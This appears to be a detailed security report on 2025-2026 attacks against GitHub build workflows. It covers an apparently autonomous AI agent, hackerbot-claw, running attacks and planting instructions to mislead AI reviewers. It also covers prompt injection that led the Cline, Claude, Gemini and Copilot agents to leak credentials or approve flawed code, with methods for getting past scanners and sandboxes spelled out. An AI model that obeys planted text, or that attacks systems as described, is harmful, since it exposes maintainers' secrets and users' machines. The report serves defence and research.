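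### How far hackerbot-claw acted on its own

The hackerbot-claw account appeared on GitHub on 20 February 2026. In its profile, the account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model. It also asked for cryptocurrency donations. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, also called the campaign autonomous. BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents.

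There is good evidence that software did much of the work. According to Pillar Security, the account's profile automatically published the results of each attempt. Datadog, a monitoring software company that was one of the targets, published exact times in Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper's *When an AI agent came knocking*. The attacker opened a pull request at 05:26:25 on 27 February, and their command ran in Datadog's build system 17 seconds later. That attempt failed, but a revised pull request 18 minutes later worked.

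An ordinary script could have acted as fast, but it would not normally rewrite a failed attack. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, found that the account used five techniques, hiding commands in branch names in one project and in file names in another. The account also wrote instructions to mislead AI agents that reviewed code or sorted bug reports for two of the targets. Both agents were based on Claude and refused to follow the instructions. Either an AI model working alone or a person using one between attempts could have planned all this.

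The theft of Trivy's token is weaker evidence of autonomy. The throwaway account that probably stole it used a ready-made script and had tried an attack on a test repository in January, before hackerbot-claw existed. Aqua Security's account of the March attack doesn't mention an AI agent either. The malware contained a label identifying TeamPCP as its maker. Aqua considers this plausible but warns that the label could be deliberately misleading.

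The campaign was also small. Hamsen and colleagues counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments in nine repositories over four days, few enough for one person to have written by hand. The November 2026 campaign, with 4,837 stolen accounts, was far larger. Snyk notes that none of the techniques used against Trivy was new. If an AI agent did the work, the main change was that each attack took so little effort. At awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go, the account tried six times in 18 hours before it stole a token that could change the repository. A persistent agent makes it riskier for small projects to assume that nobody will bother to attack them.

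The speed of an attack also limits what monitoring can do. Datadog's own AI system for checking pull requests raised an alert 33 seconds after the attacker's first pull request opened, but the attacker's command had run 16 seconds before the alert. Datadog's engineers merged a fix that afternoon, 11 hours after the attack began.

Datadog's existing restrictions limited the damage. The attacker's code ran in a job whose workflow token could write to the repository, but organisation-wide rules prevented the code from changing the main branch or any tags, or creating or approving pull requests. The job had no critical secrets, and the attacker managed only to add a branch containing a harmless commit.

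## The November 2026 campaign that used 4,837 stolen accounts

At about 12:45 UTC on 10 November 2026, someone with stolen GitHub credentials began opening harmless-looking pull requests in the repositories those credentials could change. In some of them, the attacker then added a program that stole the repository's secrets, and usually removed it within a minute. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot, after the attacker's words for the malware ("wfx") and what it stole ("loot").

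Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories, about 13 per account (Zorz, *Check your GitHub repos*, 2026). The secret stealer ran in at least 1,835 of those repositories, about 3%, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Earlier reports, such as The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026), put the number at 1,806.

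### From write access to secrets

The attacker did not exploit a flaw in GitHub. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes someone using valid tokens for real developers and bots, and repeating the same three steps:

1. The attacker pushed a branch to the repository and opened a pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes". Only an account with write access can create a branch in the repository itself, so this tested what the token could do.
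2. If the token and the repository's setup allowed it, the attacker pushed a script of about 1,500 lines to a place where the build system would run it.
3. The attacker reversed the change and deleted the record of the workflow run.

The attacker usually added the script to an existing workflow. In other repositories, the attacker put it in a new workflow on a temporary branch, an npm hook that runs whenever someone installs the project's dependencies, or a shell script that the build already used.

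Write access was enough to steal a repository's secrets because, by default, it also lets people run an edited workflow that requests them. In *wfx-loot*, Bailey (2026) advises victims to replace every credential the workflow could reach, "not just the ones it names".

About one in six of the test pull requests (10,431) went to repositories that the stolen account did not own but could change as a collaborator or organisation member. One contributor's stolen token could therefore expose a project's secrets, even if all the other contributors protected their tokens carefully.

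Nobody has established how the attacker got the tokens. StepSecurity traced 173 of the pull requests, from 19 accounts, to tokens that GitHub had issued to cloud hosting company Fly.io's app, which can act for users who connect their GitHub accounts to it. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io, and most of the campaign used other credentials, such as personal access tokens.

### What the deleted runs left behind

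A maintainer who opened an affected repository a few minutes later would have found the original files in place and no suspicious workflow run in the list. Often the only trace in that list was a skipped run number, because GitHub numbers each workflow's runs in order and does not reuse the numbers of deleted runs. The malicious commits could still be in the history, under routine titles such as "ci: refresh build cache".

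Reversing the change did not protect the victim because the job had already sent the secrets out. Deleting the log also made it harder to tell what the job had received.

The attacker took much less trouble over the test pull requests, which gave researchers a way to measure the campaign. On the morning of 12 November, StepSecurity found more than 63,000 of them. About 90% were still open, which suggests that most owners had not noticed the campaign after nearly two days.

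### Why the stealer ran in only 3% of the repositories

The test required fewer token permissions than the theft. GitHub requires a separate permission to change workflow files, so a token that could add a branch might not have been able to add a workflow. This may be why the attacker sometimes used npm hooks and shell scripts instead. Some repositories have no workflows or have them turned off. According to The Hacker News, in most of the remaining repositories, either the attacker pushed nothing after the test, or the repository's settings or the account's permissions kept the stealer from running.

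The Hacker News also reports a separate count by the security company SafeDep, which found malicious commits on the default branches of 8,093 public repositories. Together with Aikido's figures, this count suggests that the attacker followed up on about 13% of the tests and that the stealer ran in a little under a quarter of those repositories. These shares are rough because the two companies searched different places over different periods, but most of the gap seems to have arisen before the attacker pushed any malware.

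The 3% is probably too low because Aikido could see only public repositories. The script also had settings for private ones, where companies are more likely to keep deployment keys. GitHub began holding suspicious runs in July, which may have stopped some thefts. But the stealer still ran in at least 1,835 public repositories, where the holds apply automatically.

### Cloud access that survives new passwords

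The stealer collected cloud keys, SSH keys, shell histories and tokens for AI services, and used what it found to get into victims' accounts at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. At AWS it created long-lived keys, as the intruder at the European Commission had done. It also tried to change the rules for AWS roles (sets of permissions that a program can take on) so that any AWS account could use the roles.

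In Azure, the stealer added a rule accepting identity tokens from workflows in the compromised repository. GitHub recommends using such tokens instead of stored passwords. Even if a company replaced every secret it had, an attacker who could still run a workflow in that repository could sign in to Azure. Zorz notes that victims have to find and remove these changes in every cloud account connected to the affected workflows.

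At least 50 of the compromised users appear to publish packages. Automatic release jobs included the script in one PHP package and two versions of a Go module. In the Go module, the script was only in a workflow file, which Go never runs. Aikido thinks the attacker wanted build secrets and may have infected the packages by accident.

### Earlier campaigns

The method was at least a year old, since the attackers behind GhostAction had used it in September 2025. GitGuardian told SecurityWeek that those attackers were soon exploiting the AWS keys and database credentials they had stolen.

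GhostAction returned in August 2026. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports that by October GhostAction's workflow also searched each repository's files and full history for credentials, including deleted ones. The attacker used the account of one developer, the original author of an Uber project, to reach 318 repositories in 16 minutes.

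*New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) described this October wave on 9 November, a day before wfx-loot began. The two campaigns are separate, despite their similar dates and numbers. Aikido thinks different people were responsible, but accounts caught in GhostAction were significantly more likely to appear in wfx-loot. Both groups may have had tokens from the same stolen collection. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the stealer into GhostAction's workflow file, which the owners had evidently not removed.

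The prt-scan campaign, which began in March 2026, did not need stolen accounts. Like hackerbot-claw, it sent pull requests from accounts with no connection to the target projects, which had unsafe `pull_request_target` workflows. Under 10% of prt-scan's attempts succeeded. SafeDep's *prt-scan* describes how the campaign's code labelled its pull requests, because some projects run these workflows only on pull requests that a maintainer has labelled. The code returned stolen secrets through build logs and comments, so the campaign needed no server of its own.

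In May an attacker again used stolen credentials, in a campaign called Megalodon. Kowatek's *Megalodon GitHub Attack Targets 5,561 Repos with Malicious CI/CD Workflows* quotes SafeDep's finding that the attacker pushed commits with stolen personal access tokens or deploy keys, under invented names such as "build-bot" and "ci-bot". Smith's *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (2026) describes two more campaigns, Gheist and Testmetest, in which attackers used stolen developer credentials to compromise workflows and steal secrets. Smith adds that these campaigns exposed blind spots in the configuration of AI coding assistants.

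| Campaign | Date | How the attacker got in | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction | September 2025 | Stolen accounts | 817 repositories, 327 users, 3,325 secrets |
| prt-scan | From March 2026 | Pull requests from strangers | More than 250 pull requests on 3 April alone |
| Megalodon | 18 May 2026 | Stolen tokens or deploy keys | 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours |
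| GhostAction, second wave | 31 August to 30 September 2026 | Stolen accounts | 772 public repositories, 373 users and organisations |
| GhostAction, third wave | From 7 October 2026 | Stolen accounts | Tens of thousands of repositories, more than 500 accounts |
| wfx-loot | From 10 November 2026 | Stolen accounts | 61,764 repositories tested; stealer ran in at least 1,835 |

Megalodon's 5,561 repositories all received malicious commits, while most of wfx-loot's 61,764 received only a harmless test. SafeDep's count of 8,093 is therefore the better comparison. It makes wfx-loot about one and a half times as large as Megalodon, while the full total would make it eleven times as large.

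Attackers can also use a stolen account for its free computing time. *React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a campaign in which the attacker used workflows in hijacked accounts to attack other people's web servers through a known flaw, then put the servers' keys in public repositories.

### What reviews and approvals can stop

Projects can require a second person to approve any change to a workflow file. This rule would have covered the most common route in wfx-loot, since SafeDep found the stealer in an existing workflow in 7,309 of its 8,093 repositories. It would not have covered the npm hooks, which SafeDep found in 771 repositories, or the altered shell scripts, because neither is a workflow file.

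Branch protection, a set of rules for who may change a branch and how, can require review for every file. But some of the stolen bot accounts had permission to bypass the rules. The stealer also forged status checks, the marks GitHub uses to determine whether a commit has passed its tests. An administrator can make forgery harder by accepting each check only from a named app.

A forged check does not replace a human approval. The consultancy ConSol recommends requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push, and cancelling earlier approvals when the code changes. An attacker with one stolen account cannot get around these rules unless that account has permission to remove them.

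These measures need a second person, but about 83% of the test pull requests went to repositories that the stolen account owned, and many of those were probably one-person projects. Branch protection also covers only the branches an administrator has chosen, so a workflow on a new, unprotected branch can still request the repository's secrets.

Environment approvals suit this attack better because they protect the secret whichever branch or file the attacker changes. They would also have disrupted the attacker's timing, because a job waiting for approval cannot steal the protected secrets and disappear within a minute. The approval request also gives a reviewer a chance to notice the job. However, approvals protect only the secrets that the project has moved into the environment. Reviewers could also originally approve runs they had started themselves, and GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced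 an option to prevent this. If an administrator has not turned it on, a thief with a reviewer's account may be able to approve the run that steals the secrets.

Audit logs help mainly after the theft. An organisation's GitHub audit log can record that someone deleted a run, as Nx's did in May, but somebody has to be watching the log to notice. A copy of the run's own log, stored outside GitHub where the attacker could not delete it with a GitHub token, would also show investigators what the job did.

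### What GitHub has changed and what is still missing

GitHub's July hold addresses this kind of attack, since a thief with only a token cannot approve a held run. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub has not disclosed how it identifies suspicious runs or how often it expects to be wrong. Maintainers also have to decide what to check before approving a run, and might approve one just to clear the queue.

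The rules GitHub introduced in June let an administrator give someone write access without letting them start workflows. That would protect a project if an occasional contributor's token were stolen. It helps less with the tokens most useful to a thief, which belong to developers and bots that need to run builds every day.

GitHub's March plan included two changes to secrets. One would separate permission to manage secrets from write access. This would stop a thief from replacing a secret in the settings, but the attacker in wfx-loot only needed a job to use the secrets already there. The other change, which GitHub calls scoped secrets, would tie each secret to an approved branch or workflow. This should block the most common route in an attack like wfx-loot, but a stealer hidden in a shell script might still work, because the approved workflow would receive the secret as usual and then run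 the altered script. GitHub planned to offer a preview of scoped secrets by late September 2026.

GitHub also planned to stream build records to customers' own Amazon or Azure storage, which would preserve evidence that an attacker deletes from GitHub. For its own runners, it planned a firewall that an intruder could not switch off from inside the machine. A preview was due between late September and late December. Companies would list the addresses their jobs may contact. During wfx-loot, the attacker switched to sending stolen data through Telegram, so blocking the known malicious servers no longer worked. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked Telegram, unless the company's own jobs used it. The stealer could probably still have reached a cloud provider that the job needed for deployment and created new keys there.

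GitGuardian thinks the changes to secrets may be the most important part of the plan in practice. They apply only to credentials that GitHub stores as secrets, not to passwords left in a repository's history, which GhostAction's October workflow was already searching.

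## AI agents in build workflows that obey text from strangers

In the November campaign, the attacker needed a stolen account with write access to make a project's build system run the secret stealer. Some projects have put an AI agent in their build system to answer issues, GitHub's name for bug reports and requests. A stranger may be able to get such an agent to run code just by opening an issue. Someone did this to Cline, a popular AI coding tool, in January 2026, and almost three weeks later an unauthorised version of Cline appeared on npm.

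### What the agent reads and what it holds

Maintainers usually add an agent as one step in an ordinary workflow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action for this purpose. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action by September 2026.

A new issue, a comment or a pull request can start the workflow. The workflow copies text from that event, such as the issue's title, into a prompt alongside the maintainers' instructions. The action sends the prompt to the model, which responds by requesting tools, for example to read a file, run a shell command or post a comment. The action runs each tool and returns the result to the model, and these steps repeat until the task is finished.

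The job that runs the agent holds a GitHub workflow token and usually an API key for the model. Microsoft noted in a June 2026 analysis that the runner may also have cloud credentials and publishing tokens, depending on the configuration. Text from a stranger therefore reaches a program that can use the job's credentials, and often only the model's own judgement keeps it from treating that text as instructions.

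By default, Claude Code Action responds only to users with write access. Most people who report bugs don't have it, so a maintainer who wants an agent to sort their reports has to turn that check off. The ordinary `pull_request` trigger doesn't give the model's API key to jobs run on pull requests from forks, so Isbarov and colleagues consider `pull_request_target` the natural choice for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions.

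The security company Aikido publicly described this kind of workflow on 4 December 2025 and advised maintainers to limit the agent's tools and keep strangers' text out of its prompt. Seventeen days later, Cline added its triage agent, which sorted new issues.

### Cline: from an issue title to publishing tokens

Cline's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands, edit files and browse the web.

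Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the job's workflow token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code. The only other secret in the job was the Anthropic API key. A maintainer who checked these permissions might have concluded that an attacker could do little more than run up a bill and deface some issues.

Khan found a way from there to Cline's publishing credentials through the build cache, which TanStack's attacker also used in May:

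1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package. Installing it runs the attacker's script on the runner.
2. The script replaces the cached files that Cline's nightly release job will load, using the junk-data method that Khan also used on Angular.
3. At about 02:00 UTC the nightly job restores the altered files. The attacker's code now runs in a job that has the tokens for Microsoft's extension marketplace, Open VSX and npm.

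Cline's main release workflow was more secure because it did not use the cache and a maintainer had to approve each release. But the nightly tokens could publish main releases too, because both extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, and on npm Cline used one package for nightly and main releases. Khan recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate identity, which would have prevented someone with a stolen nightly token from publishing the main extension, which Cline says has five million installs.

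Since June 2026, GitHub's read-only rule for caches has blocked the second step in jobs that outsiders can start, but it does not stop the agent from running the stranger's code.

### What Khan demonstrated and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first step, using a copy of Cline's repository and his own API key, and Claude installed the package in every attempt. He worked out the rest from Cline's public workflow files and his earlier research on caches. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes.

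Someone other than Khan had already used the attack, which Bargury (2026) reconstructed in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. On 28 January an account named "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", forked Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue whose title contained instructions that Bargury says the attacker copied from Khan's tests. Khan's test repository was public, so anyone watching his accounts could have found the instructions there from 2 January. The attacker closed the issue after about five minutes and changed its title to "user error".

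Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed, and Khan recognised the failure as one that his own open-source cache-poisoning tool causes. He could not tell whether the attacker had come in through the triage agent, though he thought it the most obvious route. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working credentials for Cline's npm and Open VSX accounts.

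The evidence that "glthub-actions" opened the issue is good, but the evidence linking that account to the later release is less direct. Bargury is highly confident of the link, Khan presumes the same person was responsible, and Cline attributes the release only to "a third party".

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter. In the days before the attack, the same account had tried to break into a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, which Bargury says had invited such attempts. The package later published under Cline's name also contained no malware, which fits a demonstration. But a researcher would not normally demonstrate a flaw by installing software on strangers' computers, especially eight days after Cline had removed the faulty workflow.

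### The npm token that Cline failed to revoke

Khan forwarded the anonymous email to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all its old publishing tokens. It had revoked those for the two extension marketplaces, but on npm it had deleted the wrong token. Cline had checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but later found that the page did not list the exposed one.

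At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The release did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors, according to The Hacker News (2026).

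Cline emphasises that users suffered little harm, but Bargury objects to the low severity rating in Cline's advisory. The harm was small only because of what the attacker chose to add. The same token could have published malware that stole credentials from every computer that installed it.

Cline removed its triage agents and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also moved its npm releases to trusted publishing and now tests whether revoked credentials still work. The change to caching may matter most, because trusted publishing did not protect TanStack from a poisoned cache.

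### Comment and Control: three vendors' agents

Cline had given its agent unusually broad permissions. Other researchers looked for weaknesses in the agents that vendors supply. In April 2026 Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called Comment and Control, which worked on products from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The attacker gives the instructions and collects the stolen credentials through GitHub pull requests, issues and comments, so the attack needs no outside server (Guan, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, 2026).

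Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan put instructions in a pull request's title, and the agent followed them. It listed the credentials of the programs running on the machine, including the workflow token and the Anthropic API key, then posted them as a "security finding". Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command Guan had used and added security advice to the documentation, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan replied that blocking one command achieves little, because other commands can read the same data.

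Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its API key in a public comment after Guan's group opened an issue and added comments. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.

GitHub's Copilot agent had the strongest protection of the three. It removed credentials from the environment of the commands it ran, scanned its changes for secrets before uploading them, and restricted which websites it could reach. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, which the agent reads but GitHub does not display. The attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot, but the maintainer would see only a harmless request.

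Copilot then collected four credentials from other processes on the runner that still had them. It encoded them, so the scanner did not recognise them, and uploaded them to GitHub, which the firewall had to allow. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that posed no significant risk. After Guan showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this exposure, GitHub reopened the case and paid $500. It called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

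The Next Web reported in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* that none of the vendors published a security advisory or requested an entry in the public vulnerability database. Guan told Lyons (2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*) that some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, they had little reason to update it.

### Flaws in Claude Code Action

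Anthropic had given Claude Code Action a sandbox for workflows that outsiders can start. Shell commands in the sandbox could not read the job's credentials, but Microsoft found that the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could open a system file containing those credentials.

In Microsoft's laboratory test, text disguised as a compliance review led Claude to read that file and print the Anthropic API key in an altered form. The change kept GitHub's secret scanner from recognising the key, and Microsoft believes it also made Claude less likely to refuse. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and six days later Anthropic blocked access to sensitive system files in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code.

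Microsoft began its research after seeing real attempts at prompt injection in public repositories. In one, an attacker filed an issue disguised as a feature request, with step-by-step instructions for an agent to add hidden malicious code to a documentation page. The agent added the code, but visitors to the page would have been at risk only if someone had merged the change. The target was a fork of the real project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was rehearsing.

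GMO Flatt Security found a way around the check on who may start the agent. Only one of the action's two modes confirmed that the account was a user's, so an attacker could use the other mode to start workflows that Anthropic had meant to close to outsiders. GMO Flatt used the triage workflow in Anthropic's Claude Code repository as its example.

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security stole secrets from the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while they were running the default configurations. Meged presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. A stranger could start such an attack with a single issue, according to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

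Meged got past Claude Code Action three times in about three months:

- A Git command that the action allowed had an option that could start any program, so Meged could obtain every secret in the workflow. Anthropic removed general shell access.
- Claude Code still ran a list of read-only commands without asking, and its rule limiting them to the project's folder missed several. Meged used one to read credentials, then got them out through a public report of the run. Anthropic said it had never intended the rule as a security barrier, but closed that way out.
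- The agent could also visit about 98 websites without permission, including Hugging Face, where people share AI models and each model has a public download counter. Meged created one model page for each possible character and had the agent visit them in an order that spelled out the secret. Anthropic fixed this too.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but those commands could still read the secrets from their parent process. Meged could have used the secrets to change Gemini CLI's own code. In response, Google redesigned Gemini CLI's rules for what to trust.

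OpenAI split its workflow for duplicate issues between two runs of its Codex agent. The first read the stranger's text without a GitHub token, and the second had a token and applied the label. Both worked in the same folder, so the first could leave a file of instructions that the second would follow. OpenAI then moved the runs into separate jobs, each with its own copy of the code, and made the sandbox read-only.

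### GitInject: attacks in real workflows

Isbarov and colleagues compared products and models under the same conditions, using workflows for Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Cline's command-line tool. For each run, their GitInject program created a public GitHub repository, installed the workflow and submitted a malicious issue or pull request. After GitHub had run the real job, the program checked the result and deleted the repository. They kept the vendors' published settings, except that they switched Gemini's trigger to `pull_request_target` so that the job would have secrets to steal.

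The researchers tried eleven attacks of four kinds. Some were meant to steal credentials, some to make the agent approve bad code or overlook a flaw, one to list the owner's private repositories, and one to run up the owner's bill for the model. Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow that did apply, 15 worked on at least one model.

| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Combinations that worked |
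|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 10 | 5 |
| Manipulate a review | 6 | 5 |
| List private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the bill | 4 | 4 |

An attack's success depended heavily on where the attacker put the instructions. Coding agents commonly read a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where maintainers explain the project's conventions. A workflow that fetches a pull request for review also fetches the contributor's version of that file, and the agent's software presents it to the model as guidance from the maintainers. A stranger can therefore give the agent instructions in the maintainers' name before anyone has accepted the change.

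The next table compares such files with ordinary text in a pull request or issue. It leaves out the billing attack and two tests on Cline's tool.

| Model | Attacks that worked through ordinary text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
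| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle weakness in how it compared tokens. Claude reported the weakness when it reviewed the module normally. When the pull request also contained an instruction file assigning such checks to another team, Claude called the comparison sound and raised only minor points. The attack needed no shell command or credential.

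The billing attack worked on every product. An attacker could spend nothing and cost the owner up to $1.11 by filling a pull request to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters.

The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result. Rewording each of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways did not change the results either. But five runs are few, and by the paper's own calculation, an attack that failed every time might still succeed in as many as 43% of further attempts. The instruction-file attacks on Claude also worked in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, unlike the other two platforms, attackers could also steal a token every time with ordinary text in a pull request.

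### Why simulators missed the attacks

Earlier tests of prompt injection usually simulate the agent's tools, which is faster and cheaper than running real jobs. Isbarov and colleagues put 69 test cases through three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, to see what simulation misses. On GitHub, 14 of the cases had succeeded and 55 had failed. AgentDojo missed ten of the successes and wrongly predicted success in eight of the failures. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 successes.

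Many of the thefts depended on details of GitHub's runners. For example, GitHub's standard checkout step saves the workflow token in a settings file next to the code, where an agent can read it. A simulated runner has no such file, so the simulator records the attack as failed even if the model does what the attacker wants. Real runners also block some attacks that a simulator would allow, because they restrict network access or hide certain variables.

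GitHub's rules can also determine whether an attack works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack in which a failed test's error message would make an agent move a release tag. It worked all five times from the repository owner's account, but from a stranger's fork the job never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow needs. The researchers therefore dropped the attack, though a simulator would have reported it as a serious flaw. They do not fault the simulators, whose makers never meant them to reproduce a build system.

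### Defences that depend on the model's judgement

A maintainer can warn the agent in its prompt that issues and pull requests come from strangers and contain no instructions for it. Microsoft recommends this and telling the agent to refuse anything outside its one task, but only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. Vendors also train models to resist prompt injection. Six of the nine models tested in GitInject refused every theft or manipulation attempted through ordinary text, and two Claude-based agents refused hackerbot-claw's instructions in February.

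Refusal is less dependable when the request looks routine. The GitInject issues that Claude refused to obey asked it to reveal a token or list private repositories. Khan's issue title asked it to install a tool before starting work, and Claude complied every time. The harmful code was in the package, which ran before Claude could inspect it. The models and wording differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model needs to question ordinary requests as well as alarming ones.

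Maintainers cannot safely assume that upgrading to a newer model will prevent this kind of attack. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files that had misled older models from the same companies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both files.

### Defences outside the model

Other defences limit what the agent can do even if an attacker has fooled it. Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these defences against nine attacks delivered through pull requests, and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks.

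| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not save the workflow token beside the code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Remove shell access and other unneeded tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove instruction files and other Markdown text before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All three of the above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let only trusted authors start the agent | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
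| All four of the above | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line in the workflow and had no downside in these tests, so the researchers recommend it for every project, whether or not it uses an agent. It does not protect the model's API key. Removing the agent's tools stopped the tested thefts but not the manipulated reviews, because an agent without tools can still overlook a flaw.

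The check on callers blocked all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It would not catch a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged. It also works only if its own code is correct, and GMO Flatt showed that the check in Claude Code Action was flawed.

A token that cannot change code limits the damage if it is stolen, but at Cline, as at TanStack, the job could still write to the release workflow's cache. Limiting permissions also does not prevent a misleading review. In GitInject, an agent that could not merge code still reported no problems with bad code, and a maintainer who trusted the report might have merged it.

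Splitting the work between two jobs gives more protection. The first job reads the stranger's text and has no write permission. It passes on a short result, such as the name of a label, and the second job checks that the label exists and applies it. A misdirected agent might then choose the wrong label, but it could not publish a package. The jobs must not share a folder, as OpenAI's first design shows. If the second job also uses a model, attackers can hide instructions in the result. GitInject did not test this arrangement.

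Microsoft suggests the "Agents Rule of Two" for choosing among these measures: a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted text, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Cline's workflow combined all three. The rule is hard to follow exactly, because an agent that answers strangers usually needs an API key for its model. A maintainer can at least give that workflow its own key and watch for unusual use, as Microsoft also advises.

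### How much access an agent needs

Maintainers have good reasons to give agents more access. Cline wanted its agent to respond first to every issue so that its developers would have less work. An agent that can run the code may reproduce a bug or fix a failing test, while one that can only read it may just guess at the cause. If only team members can start the agent, it doesn't help with the bug reports from strangers that take up maintainers' time. GitHub can hold each outsider's run for approval, which would prevent every attack in GitInject as long as the maintainer refused the malicious runs. However, someone would then have to read each contribution before the agent does.

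Guan replies that an agent should get access on the same terms as a new employee, and that nobody would give an intern production credentials for sorting issues. After its own incident, Cline concluded that letting an agent run shell commands while it processes strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It said any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell access.

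The disagreement mainly concerns tasks that require running code. An agent can label an issue, find duplicates or ask for missing details without running anything, and Cline could have kept those functions. Reproducing a bug requires running code, so a maintainer could read the report first and then start the agent on a runner with no publishing credentials and no shared cache. GitInject's results suggest that removing tools makes an agent moderately less useful, since it prevented one of five ordinary tasks, but five tasks are too few to show what a busy project would lose.

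Read access needs limits too. A triage agent that can read only a public repository has little to reveal, but one that can also read the organisation's private repositories needs only permission to comment to make their contents public.

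## GitLost, July 2026: an AI agent that published private files

In early July 2026, the security company Noma Security showed how a stranger could get an AI agent to copy a file from an organisation's private repository into a public comment. The stranger only had to open an issue in one of the organisation's public repositories, without stealing an account or running any code. Noma named the weakness GitLost and demonstrated it on its own repositories. In September, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed use of it in a real attack.

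### One question in a public issue

The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub has offered as a preview since February 2026. A maintainer describes a job in plain English in a file that starts with a short block of settings. A GitHub program turns the file into an ordinary workflow that runs an agent based on Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini.

mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the settings from Noma's public test repository. The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue, and the agent could post one comment in reply. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's note after a meeting, with a short list of questions. One was about the colour of a login page. Another asked for the contents of the public repository's README, the file that introduces a project, and the last asked for the same file from a private repository.

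The researchers then assigned the issue themselves, which started the workflow. The agent answered every question, and its public comment included the private README. That file contained only a heading and a three-word description, but the agent could have posted anything else its token allowed it to read.

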